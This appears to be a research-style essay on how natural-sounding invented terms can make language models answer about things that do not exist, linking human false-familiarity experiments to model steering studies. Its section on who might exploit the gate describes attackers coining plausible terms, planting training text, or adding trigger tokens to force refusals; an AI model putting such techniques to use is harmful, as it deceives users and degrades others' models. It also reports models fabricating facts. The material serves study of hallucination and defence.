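# How Fluent Inventions Can Make Language Models Misjudge What They Know

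## What is a model's knowledge boundary, and how could someone exploit it?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People mostly use it to answer questions, and it can answer fluently whether or not it has learned anything about the subject. Its knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from what it learned in training and those it cannot. Researchers can test how a model behaves beyond that line by asking it about something that does not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, did this with more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, including "entermolecule chemistry". They combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into a new word, replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it, and kept the result because it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then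 asked models questions such as "What does 'X' mean?", with the invented term in place of X.

A model can reply that it does not recognise the term, or it can make up a definition. When asked about another of the inventions, the "Delta Air train crash", Google's Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented.

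The second kind of reply is an abstention. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses high uncertainty, or points out what is wrong with the question, but not if it simply answers the question as written. Jung and Gonen adapted those instructions to also count requests for more context and answers to a corrected version of the question. Their hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain.

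### Tokens, probabilities and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. Tokens are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones, so "chemistry" may be one token and "entermolecule" several. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and dividing it by the number of tokens makes long and short phrases comparable. If a phrase has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the natural logarithms are about −0.7, −2.3 and −3.9, and the average is −2.3. An average closer to zero means the phrase is more predictable to the model.

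To compute those probabilities, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can read and change these numbers.

### The boundary and the gate

The boundary of a model's knowledge is blurred, and it moves with the phrasing of the question and the time the model gets to reason. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) puts a fact inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording of the question, and outside if no wording works. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate storage from recall. They treat a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able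 to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band first played at that club. The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but they could not recall 25–33% without reasoning step by step before answering.

Invented terms avoid most of this trouble. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes knowledge that people can put into words, knowledge held in a model's parameters, and knowledge that tests have confirmed the model can give in its answers. An invented term falls outside all three because there is nothing to know about it, so a tester can say in advance which replies would be wrong.

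The self-knowledge gate is whatever decides, from an estimate of what the model knows, whether to answer a question, look it up or abstain. It need not be a separate part of the system. In a plain chat model, the same computation produces both the decision and the words, while in an assistant with a search tool, the surrounding software may help make the decision. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that gains in factual accuracy have come mostly from storing more facts, which moves the knowledge boundary outward, and much less from better awareness of where the boundary lies.

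The gate can go wrong because three properties of a term usually occur together: its parts and their order follow the ordinary patterns of language, it appeared in the training text, and training left facts about it in the model. "Nuclear chemistry" has all three properties, while "entermolecule chemistry" has only the first. A surname that occurs in thousands of membership lists with no further information has the first two, but the model has no facts about it. Familiarity suggests that a term has appeared before, but it does not show that the model has stored any facts about it.

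Token probabilities give a rough idea of how such a signal can behave. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a familiarity estimate for statements about city locations. In eight models, the estimate was about 0.14–0.25 for true statements and about 0.02 for statements with synthetic names. For fictional material it was 0.15–0.19, which is within the range for true statements. The estimate thus separated material the models had probably seen from material they had not, but gave little indication of whether any of it was true.

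Current models also sometimes claim to recognise invented names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) paired 995 public figures with synthetic names matched by region and gender, excluding any that belonged to a notable person. They asked three models whether they recognised each name as a specific individual and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5.1% of the synthetic names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. The names looked ordinary, which may have been enough to prompt these claims, although a few could belong to obscure people who appeared in the models' training data.

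### A score, a threshold and two errors

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a simple picture of the gate. Each term gets a familiarity score. If the score is above a threshold the model answers, and otherwise it abstains. Two errors are possible: answering about the unknown, and abstaining on the known, or over-abstention. Let H be the share of known terms that the model answers about and F the share of unknown terms that it answers about. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who apply the theory to a model's decision whether to act, give the standard formulas:

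d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the scores of known and unknown terms are. The criterion, c, measures where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the two groups of scores, and a positive value means a bias against answering.

A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found two small models with nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Sensitivity and criterion can also change separately between releases. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents abstain when they should, a newer DeepSeek model distinguished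 tasks it should act on from those it should not about as well as its predecessor (d′ of 1.32 against 1.27), but had a clearly stronger bias towards acting.

There is direct evidence that some models work roughly like this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, with a gradual change around that point. They also steered Gemma 3 27B by pushing its activations towards patterns typical of high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Changes in confidence accounted for about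 two thirds of the effect, and changes in the decision rule for about a quarter. The experiment shows that higher confidence can lead a model to answer instead of abstaining while its decision rule stays mostly the same. It does not show that an invented term can produce the same shift, because all the questions had real answers.

Suppose a model scores terms from 0 to 10 and answers whenever the score is above 5. A tester tries five known terms and five clumsily invented ones. An attacker then rewords the invented terms to sound more natural, which raises each score by two points. This can push an invented term above 5, so the model answers when it shouldn't.

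| | Scores of known terms | Scores of invented terms | Known terms answered | Invented terms answered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy inventions | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 6.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.88 |
| Natural-sounding inventions | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 8.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.68 |

The threshold has not moved and the model treats known terms as before, but it now explains three invented terms instead of one. AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a random known term scores above a random unknown one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Of the 25 pairs, 22 were in the right order before the rewording and 17 after it. Sensitivity drops from 1.68 to 0.59. The criterion, c, also appears to change, from 0 to −0.55, because it is measured from the midpoint of the scores, which has risen. A tester who saw only the answers could wrongly conclude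 that the model had become more reckless.

Raising the threshold is a poor fix because, at 6.75, the model would again explain only one invention but would abstain on two of the five known terms instead of one. Yona and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulation of a related task, separating a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Published AUROC values for that task mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and still about 28% at 0.85. Good average calibration doesn't solve this problem. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

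### Who might exploit the gate

The attacker writes text that a model reads or is trained on. The attacker may be the user who types the question, or someone who writes a web page, product listing or job application that a model will later read. An attacker may also plant text where developers are likely to collect training data.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses the usual division: a white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker sees some internal quantities such as probabilities, and a black-box attacker sees only the output. Steering of the kind Kumaran and colleagues used needs white-box access, while coining a plausible term needs no access. A black-box attacker can also ask the model for its confidence and use the reply as feedback for the next attempt.

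The attacker's most obvious aim is a false answer, such as an assistant confirming that a made-up ingredient is well established. Another is to make the model skip a look-up. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain when asked about terms the researchers had invented, probably because the search finds nothing. A model that mistakes such a term for a known one may never search. Dong and colleagues describe this failure more generally as answering from memory when a tool was needed. The attacker may also want a needless refusal, which requires lowering the score of a known subject. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents attacks that alter a prompt or append trigger tokens to it to lower the model's stated confidence.

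Wang and Song come closest to testing what someone could do by controlling only a name. They gave models job-applicant notes that mentioned nothing but hobbies. When the applicant had a celebrity's name, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated leadership 0.28 points higher on a ten-point scale, from a base of 1.08. They also showed that instructions can change whether a model fills in an answer while the names stay the same. When the notes gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in a celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for synthetic names, and promising a bonus for every specific label widened the gap to 29.3 points. The simplest reading is that the bonus lowered the model's threshold for answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or near zero throughout. The celebrity names were real and famous, so an attack that tunes an invented term until a model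 treats it as familiar remains an inference from separate findings.

Most failures involve no attacker. People misspell things, half-remember names and ask about obscure subjects, and Jung and Gonen found that models treat rare real terms much as they treat invented ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such guesses to how models are trained and graded. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further tuning. Later tuning does not stop the guessing, because most tests give a point for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

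### What "fluency" can mean for a model

The worked example assumed that natural wording raises the score. For a model, "natural" or "fluent" can mean at least three measurable things. The wording may be predictable, with a high log-probability, it may consist of few and common tokens, or it may resemble terms in the model's training data, as "entermolecule chemistry" resembles "nuclear chemistry". These properties often occur together, but not always. For example, a term one letter away from a famous name closely resembles it but may still split into unusual tokens.

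Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses the log-probability of a model's own answer as a sign of confidence and calls it "a fluency measure". This differs from the log-probability of the term in the question, which an attacker controls directly.

None of these is a feeling of ease. A standard model does about the same arithmetic for a common token as for a rare one, so nothing in it corresponds to a reader finding one word easy and the next one hard. Models also divide words differently from readers. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) points out that frequency alone determines how words are split into tokens, and reports that models show little of the sensitivity to word parts that helps people process made-up words. Human fluency can suggest what to test in a model, but only experiments on models can show whether the same wording misleads them.

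## Why do people feel that they know a word they have never seen?

People cannot look through their memories to check whether a word is there, so they judge partly by how easily they can read or understand it. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Reading a word once makes it easier to read again, so ease is a reasonable sign that they have seen it before. But clear print or a common pattern of letters can also make a new word easy to read, and people may then feel that they know it. Ease also affects judgments that have little to do with memory. Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus, in *Attributions of Fluency*, cite an experiment in which people rated invented amusement-park rides as less risky if the names were easy to pronounce (Chunta) than if they were hard (Vaiveahtoishi).

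Most experiments on false familiarity use a recognition test. Participants study a list, then see its items mixed with new ones and call each item "old" or "new". Calling a new item old is a false alarm. Tam (2006), in *Fluency-Based Production and Memorability-Based Reduction of False Alarms in Recognition Memory*, describes an early example by Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard. Participants saw seven words for 60 milliseconds each, followed by a test word behind light or heavy visual noise. They read the words behind light noise faster and were more likely to say those words had just appeared, whether or not they had.

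### The HENSION experiment

*Why Do Strangers Feel Familiar, but Friends Don't?* (Whittlesea and Williams, 1998) found that the easiest items do not always feel the most familiar, so ease alone does not explain the feeling of familiarity. In one experiment, participants studied a list of real words (such as CURTAIN), regular nonwords that are easy to pronounce (such as HENSION), and irregular nonwords that are not (such as STOFWUS). At the test, they read each item aloud, decided whether it was a real word, and then called it old (on the studied list) or new.

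Participants read real words fastest, regular nonwords next and irregular nonwords slowest. But they made the most false alarms on regular nonwords, calling 37% of the new ones old, against 16% of new real words and 9% of new irregular nonwords. Whittlesea and Williams named this pattern the hension effect. A companion experiment used nonwords that sound like real words, such as PHRAUG, which sounds like "frog". Participants called 43% of the new ones old, against 19% of new real words and 14% of other new nonwords, such as BELINT.

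Participants who called an item "old" were claiming that it had been on the study list, not that it was an English word. They had just decided whether HENSION was a word, so they could feel that they had seen it while knowing that it meant nothing. One of Tam's own experiments comes closer to testing whether people mistake invented words for real ones. Students sorted items into English and non-English words, and they mistook regular nonwords for English about 16% of the time, compared with about 4% for irregular nonwords.

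### Ease, or surprising ease?

The simplest explanation is that people take ease of reading directly as familiarity. HENSION follows common English spelling, so a reader gets through it quickly. The reader does not notice that the spelling is the cause, takes the ease as a sign of having seen the item before, and calls it old. This explains why HENSION draws more false alarms than STOFWUS, but not why CURTAIN, which is even easier to read, draws fewer than HENSION.

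Many psychologists fill that gap with recollection, the remembering of details from an actual encounter. On this view, people recognise things through a quick sense of familiarity and through slower recollection, and most false alarms come from familiarity. The theory also accounts for a finding by Johnston, Dark and Jacoby, which Tam reviews. Their participants read the old items they wrongly called new faster than the new items they wrongly called old, so something besides ease of reading must have influenced their answers.

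Whittlesea and Williams proposed discrepancy attribution instead. In their view, something feels familiar when processing it is easier than the person expected, or otherwise differs from what they expected. A reader finds HENSION easy to pronounce and so expects it to have a meaning, but none comes to mind. The reader notices the mismatch but not its cause, and attributes it to having seen the word before. CURTAIN is easy to pronounce and has a meaning, and STOFWUS is hard to pronounce and has none, so neither is surprising. PHRAUG is surprising because it looks like nonsense but sounds like a word. The same reasoning explains why a shop clerk seen on a bus can feel intensely familiar, while one's spouse at home does not.

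Their follow-up work offered some support. Participants rated regular nonwords as easy to pronounce 91% of the time, nearly as often as real words (99%), but as similar to English words only 57% of the time, against 84% for real words. *The source of feelings of familiarity* (2000) reports that items that feel strongly familiar on their own feel new in a rhyme or a meaningful context. When participants had to pick a rhyme for a nonword before judging it, for example matching PINGLE with BINGLE, false alarms fell from 28% to 23%. When nonwords ended a sentence such as "The old priest gave the nuns his …", the false alarm rate was only 8%. *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001) adds that people do not notice such mismatches automatically, and that whether they do depends on the attitude they take to the task.

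Tam offers simpler explanations for these results. After the rhyming task, participants may have attributed the ease of reading PINGLE to BINGLE, which they had just read. A nonword at the end of a sensible sentence is slow to read, so participants had little ease to misinterpret. The theory also has trouble explaining why words like BLESSING, which completes the sentence about the priest as a reader might expect, drew more false alarms (21%) than words that did not fit (10%). Whittlesea and Williams replied that a word can fit surprisingly well, particularly after a pause. Tam objects that nobody has measured this surprise separately from the false alarms it is supposed to explain, so almost any result can be made to agree with the theory.

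### Removing the surprise

Tam then tried to remove the surprise, reasoning that the hension effect should disappear with it. In the first of four experiments, 27 students read each test item aloud and on some trials saw how long they had taken. Tam falsified some of these times, adding 350 milliseconds for regular nonwords to make them seem hard and subtracting 350 for irregular ones. False alarms for regular nonwords stayed at 37% whether the feedback was true, false or absent. This was a weak test, because few people know whether 1,200 milliseconds is fast for reading a word. In the next experiment, Tam replaced the times with the labels "fast", "average" and "slow", assigned at random. Across all three types of item, the false alarm rate was 37% after "fast" and 32% after "slow", so telling students that they had read an item quickly had a small effect.

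In the third experiment, some students had to decide whether each item was English before they called it old or new. This made them slower to process regular nonwords than irregular ones (1,620 against 1,381 milliseconds), because regular nonwords look so much like real words. The regular nonwords still led to more false alarms.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to invented terms. Tam told 24 students that some of the items were very rare English words, and showed a definition before half of the test items. The definitions of real words were genuine, but Tam made up the rest, defining HENSION as a style of Peruvian pottery and STOFWUS as to sweeten a medicine with syrup. If HENSION feels familiar because it surprisingly lacks a meaning, supplying one should reduce the effect. But false alarms for regular nonwords rose from 36% to 45% with definitions. They also rose for the other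 items, and there was no evidence that the size of the rise depended on the type of item.

| False alarms | Regular nonwords | Real words | Irregular nonwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlesea and Williams | 37% | 16% | 9% |
| Tam, no feedback on speed | 37% | 17% | 18% |
| Tam, third experiment, all conditions | 35% | 20% | 29% |
| Tam, no definition | 36% | 25% | 29% |
| Tam, with definition | 45% | 31% | 33% |

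The experiment cannot show whether made-up words felt known because their definitions were plausible or because the definitions interrupted people before they judged the words. Other experiments have found that almost any small task just before a recognition judgment, even arithmetic, makes people say "old" more often, and Tam notes the resemblance.

Tam's explanation is that people judge nonwords mostly by how easy they are to process, but judge real words partly by whether they would have remembered them. Someone who sees CURTAIN on the test and doesn't remember it can reason that they would have remembered it if they had seen it before. Later experiments in the thesis support this, because false alarms fell for items that Tam had made more memorable. People can't reason this way about HENSION because they don't expect to remember a meaningless string.

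Cleary, Morris and Langley (2007), in *Recognition Memory for Novel Stimuli*, found that a regular structure usually helps people tell old items from new ones. It may increase false alarms only when the regular items also resemble items on the study list. Regular nonwords also tend to resemble real words more closely. HENSION is one letter away from TENSION, and regular nonwords have more such neighbours on average than irregular ones. The original experiment therefore cannot show whether HENSION fools people because its spelling is regular or because it resembles a word they know.

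On balance, the evidence favours ease combined with expectations about memory over surprise. Surprise remains possible because Tam had no independent way to check that the manipulations had removed it. The difference matters for test design. If people judge familiarity directly from ease, each increase in ease should make an item feel more familiar. If surprise is the cause, a moderately easy item can feel more familiar than a very easy one, as Whittlesea and Williams reported, so a test that compares only two levels of ease could miss the effect.

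### Names that became famous

People can also mistake familiarity for knowledge about the world. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) asked students to read names aloud and later to judge which names in a longer list belonged to famous people. Most students recognise the famous names, such as Christopher Wren, but can't say what the person did. The other names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, were not famous.

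In the first experiment, with 64 students, reading a non-famous name once roughly doubled the chance that a student would later call it famous, from 13% to 25%. While reading, half of the students also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. This made their memory of the list much worse. They recognised 43% of the names they had read, compared with 65% for students who had only read. But the distraction made no difference to the false fame effect, as reading a name still raised the chance that they would call it famous from 14% to 25%.

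Reading also made truly famous names more likely to be judged famous, from 49% to 66% among students who had only read. The group averages for those students give a d′ of 1.10 between famous and non-famous names when they had read neither, and 1.09 when they had read both. If they had read only the non-famous names, they would have judged 49% of the famous names and 25% of the non-famous names to be famous, and d′ would drop to 0.65. Known and unknown items therefore stay about as easy to tell apart when all of them become more familiar, but become harder to tell apart when only the unknown ones do, as when an attacker rewords only the invented terms.

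In the second experiment, students read only non-famous names, and the researchers told them so before the fame test. Anyone who remembered reading a name could then be sure it was not famous. Students who had given the list their full attention judged 19% of the names they had read to be famous, compared with 31% of new non-famous names. Students who had listened for digits while reading showed the opposite pattern, with 27% for names they had read and 17% for new ones. In the third experiment, students listened for digits during the fame test instead, and the result was similar (28% against 14%). So remembering where a name comes from keeps people from mistaking familiarity for fame, but it takes attention, both when they first read the name and when they judge it.

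People's expectations also affect how familiar a name must be before they call it famous. Banaji had participants pronounce 72 names and judge their fame one or two days later. Participants judged men famous more readily than women because they required less evidence for familiar male names.

### The feeling of knowing

People often sense that they know an answer before they have found it, and they use this feeling of knowing to decide whether to keep searching their memory. The feeling is the closest human counterpart to the self-knowledge gate because it comes before the answer and affects whether there will be one. Psychologists have two main explanations for it.

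According to Lynne Reder's cue-familiarity account, people feel that they know an answer because the words in the question are familiar. Recent exposure to some of those words should then make people more confident that they can answer, but no better at answering, and Reder found this pattern. Asher Koriat's accessibility account attributes the feeling to the fragments that come to mind when a person starts to look for the answer, such as a first letter or a related fact. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling. People cannot tell at this stage whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

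An invented term can create a feeling of knowing in both ways. Someone asked about "annualized credit" knows both words and quickly thinks of loans and interest rates. They can't tell from the feeling that the phrase as a whole refers to nothing.

Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) showed that when people judge their own memory, how easily they recall events can matter more than how many they recall. They asked some participants to recall four childhood events and others to recall twelve. Those who recalled twelve were more likely to conclude that they could not remember large parts of their childhood, because recalling that many had been hard. The effect shrank when the researchers led them to blame the task, rather than their memory, for the difficulty.

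Familiarity can also make people feel that they know what will happen next. *New psychology research sheds light on the mystery of deja vu* (Dolan, 2025) reports experiments in which people had this feeling when a new scene seemed familiar, although they could not predict what came next.

### Claiming to know what does not exist

Over-claiming is claiming to know something that does not exist. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus measured it by asking people how familiar they were with a long list of names and concepts, some of which he had invented. Claiming to know a real item counts as a hit and claiming to know an invented one counts as a false alarm, so the same signal-detection formulas can separate what people know from how readily they claim to know things.

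Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked who over-claims most. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who rated themselves highly in biology over-claimed in biology.

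To test whether these people simply wanted to look clever, the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms in a list would be made up. Self-rated experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms such as "meta-toxins". The researchers then used a geography quiz to change how much people thought they knew. People who took an easy quiz felt well informed afterwards, and they were more likely to claim knowledge of nonexistent places, such as Cashmere, Oregon, than people who took a hard quiz or no quiz. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the result supports the idea that confidence helps cause such claims. People seem to infer that they know a term partly from how much they think they know about its field.

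Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts over-claim less, while people who only see themselves as experts over-claim more. Greater knowledge reduced over-claiming most among people who also rated their own expertise highly.

All of the invented terms in these experiments recombine ordinary parts. "Fixed-rate deduction", for example, joins two terms that are common in writing about money. The experiments show that people over-claim knowledge of natural-sounding terms, but they can't show that the natural sound is the reason, because they didn't compare these terms with clumsier inventions.

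### When the effect shrinks

People stop mistaking ease for memory when they can see where the ease comes from. Jacoby and Whitehouse showed a word just before each test item in a recognition test. When this word matched the test item and appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, participants called the item "old" more often. When the matching word stayed on the screen for 600 milliseconds, participants noticed an obvious cause for the ease and overcorrected for it, calling the item "old" less often than they otherwise would.

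People do not make this correction in every judgment. Bernstein (2005), in *Making Sense of Memory*, gave students trivia questions followed by a possible answer, such as "cheetah" for the fastest animal. He also showed them either the same word or an unrelated one for 200 milliseconds, long enough to read. One group said whether the answer had been on an earlier list. They said yes less often when the repeated word came right before the answer; for correct answers from the list, the rate fell from 75% to 69%. Another group said whether the answer was true, and repetition made them say yes more often. For wrong answers that had not been on the list, "true" responses rose from 26% to 32% when the repeated word came before the question, and from 28% to 31% when it came after. Bernstein's explanation is that people have to work out where a feeling comes from when they remember an event, but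 usually not when they decide whether to believe a fact. Users who ask an assistant whether something is real and what it is are also asking about facts.

A general warning that some nonwords are easy to read reduces false familiarity less than a visible cause of that ease does. The hension effect remained even when Whittlesea and Williams told participants that the regular nonwords had been designed to be easy to read, advised them to discount the ease, and labelled each one an "easy nonword" during the test.

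### Four predictions for language models

These findings suggest four predictions about what fools a model into answering questions about fabricated terms instead of abstaining.

1. Natural-sounding inventions fool a model more than clumsy ones. HENSION against STOFWUS is the human precedent, and Tam found the same difference in every experiment, though its size varied. The nearest test for a model compares terms with higher and lower log-probabilities. It should use several levels, since the surprise account allows for a peak in the middle.

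2. An invention that resembles a known term fools a model more than one that does not. People who study "bed", "blanket" and "night" later claim to have seen "sleep" almost as often as they recognise the words they did study. A fair test has to hold log-probability constant while it varies the resemblance, because the human experiments often changed both at once.

3. Wording that takes a term's existence for granted fools a model more than wording that leaves the matter open. "How does X work?" should draw more false explanations than "Does X exist?" This prediction has the weakest human support of the four. Tam's definitions raised false alarms, but possibly only by interrupting the students, and the over-claiming experiments did not vary the presupposition in the question. According to OBHDP (2025), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning have since proposed that over-claiming depends on the information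 around the question, which at least points the same way.

4. Repeating an invention makes a model more likely to treat it as known. False fame needed only one reading. Maddox and Estes showed people nonwords between one and four times before a study list, and false alarms rose with the number of exposures. Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

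The comparison with people may fail in several ways. Part of the hension effect appears to depend on speech. Tam describes work by Cleary and co-workers in which participants repeated "hi-ya" aloud throughout the test so that they could not silently pronounce the items, and the difference between regular and irregular nonwords disappeared. A text model does not pronounce words, and whether it answers need not depend on how predictable the text is to it.

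Repetition may also affect a model differently in a conversation than in training. The students in the fame experiments were misled because they forgot where they had read a name. If an invented term appeared earlier in a conversation, the model can still access that text and could, in principle, trace the familiarity to its source. It has no such record of its training text, so the human findings may apply better to documents planted in training data than to repetition within a chat.

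A model can also explain an invented term by guessing, without having mistaken it for a familiar one. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage models to guess. A rise in false explanations would therefore fit the fluency hypothesis without confirming it. Stronger evidence would show that natural wording raises the model's internal signal of familiarity, and that this increase causes the model to answer.

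## How does a language model tell a familiar name from an unfamiliar one?

Researchers have found a signal of familiarity in the activations of several models. By strengthening or weakening it, they can make a model invent facts about a person who does not exist, or decline to answer questions about a famous one. It is much less clear how much models rely on this signal when no one alters it.

### Declining by default

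Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) and the research behind it give one account of the mechanism, based on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that become active when the text involves a particular thing, such as sport or a first name. They then traced how features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced the first word of its reply.

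Outside a chat, the model continues whatever text it receives. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball", because such a sentence usually ends with the name of a sport and the model had no other information to use. But when the researchers asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

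According to the researchers, training as an assistant gave the model a tendency to decline by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active in any conversation between a person and an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate enough "known entity" and "known answer" features to inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin activates nothing that could inhibit the group, so the model declines to answer.

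The researchers tested the explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well above their levels in the original questions to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

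The gate can fail when the model recognises a name but has not stored the fact it is asked for. The researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known, the model declined to answer. Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan question were also active in the Karpathy question, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

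Karpathy is a real person, so the familiarity signal was correct. The model's mistake was to treat familiarity with him as knowledge of his papers. Someone might exploit the same weakness by attributing an invented theorem to a famous mathematician, but this example does not test that.

### Finding the features in an open model

Much of the later work uses Google's Gemma 2 models because anyone can download them and inspect their activations. At each layer, Gemma 2 2B represents every token as a list of 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model encodes far more properties than the list has numbers and spreads each property over many of them.

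A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these properties. It turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, a(x), in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not:

x ≈ a(x) · W + b

Each entry of a(x) is a latent, and each latent has its own row d in the matrix W. The row is a direction that the latent adds to the rebuilt activations in proportion to its value. Suppose the activations for "Michael Jordan" consist of 8 parts of a "basketball" direction and 5 parts of a "known person" direction. The long list would then contain an 8, a 5 and otherwise zeros. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for every latent in use:

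loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ · (number of latents that are not zero)

The penalty forces the network to describe each activation with few latents, and people can often name what these respond to. Nobody specifies the properties in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent represents. They can also steer the model with a latent by adding its direction d to the activation x, giving x + αd, where α sets the strength.

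Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for latents that respond to whether a model knows an entity. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. For every latent, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities. They chose the latents that did best on their worst category, which ruled out any that only worked for basketball players. The best ones were in the middle layers.

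Small changes to a famous name could switch which latent was activated. "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-entity latent, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-entity latent. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a name can resemble a famous one and still not register as familiar. The unknown-entity latents were also more active on songs that came out after the models' training data ended.

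### Steering towards invention or refusal

Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, it declined to answer some of them. When they added the unknown-entity direction, it declined nearly all of them. Adding that direction also made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made the model decline only slightly less often, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to answer about. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

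The researchers found these latents with autoencoders trained on the base model, which Google had not yet tuned for chat. The latents also affected whether the chat version declined to answer, so tuning probably connected an existing signal to a new behaviour instead of creating the signal.

The signal also seems to affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, copy an entity's attributes from its name to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction weakened their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it. Raising a name's familiarity may therefore make the model more likely to answer and also increase its attention to the name, even though it may have no facts to retrieve.

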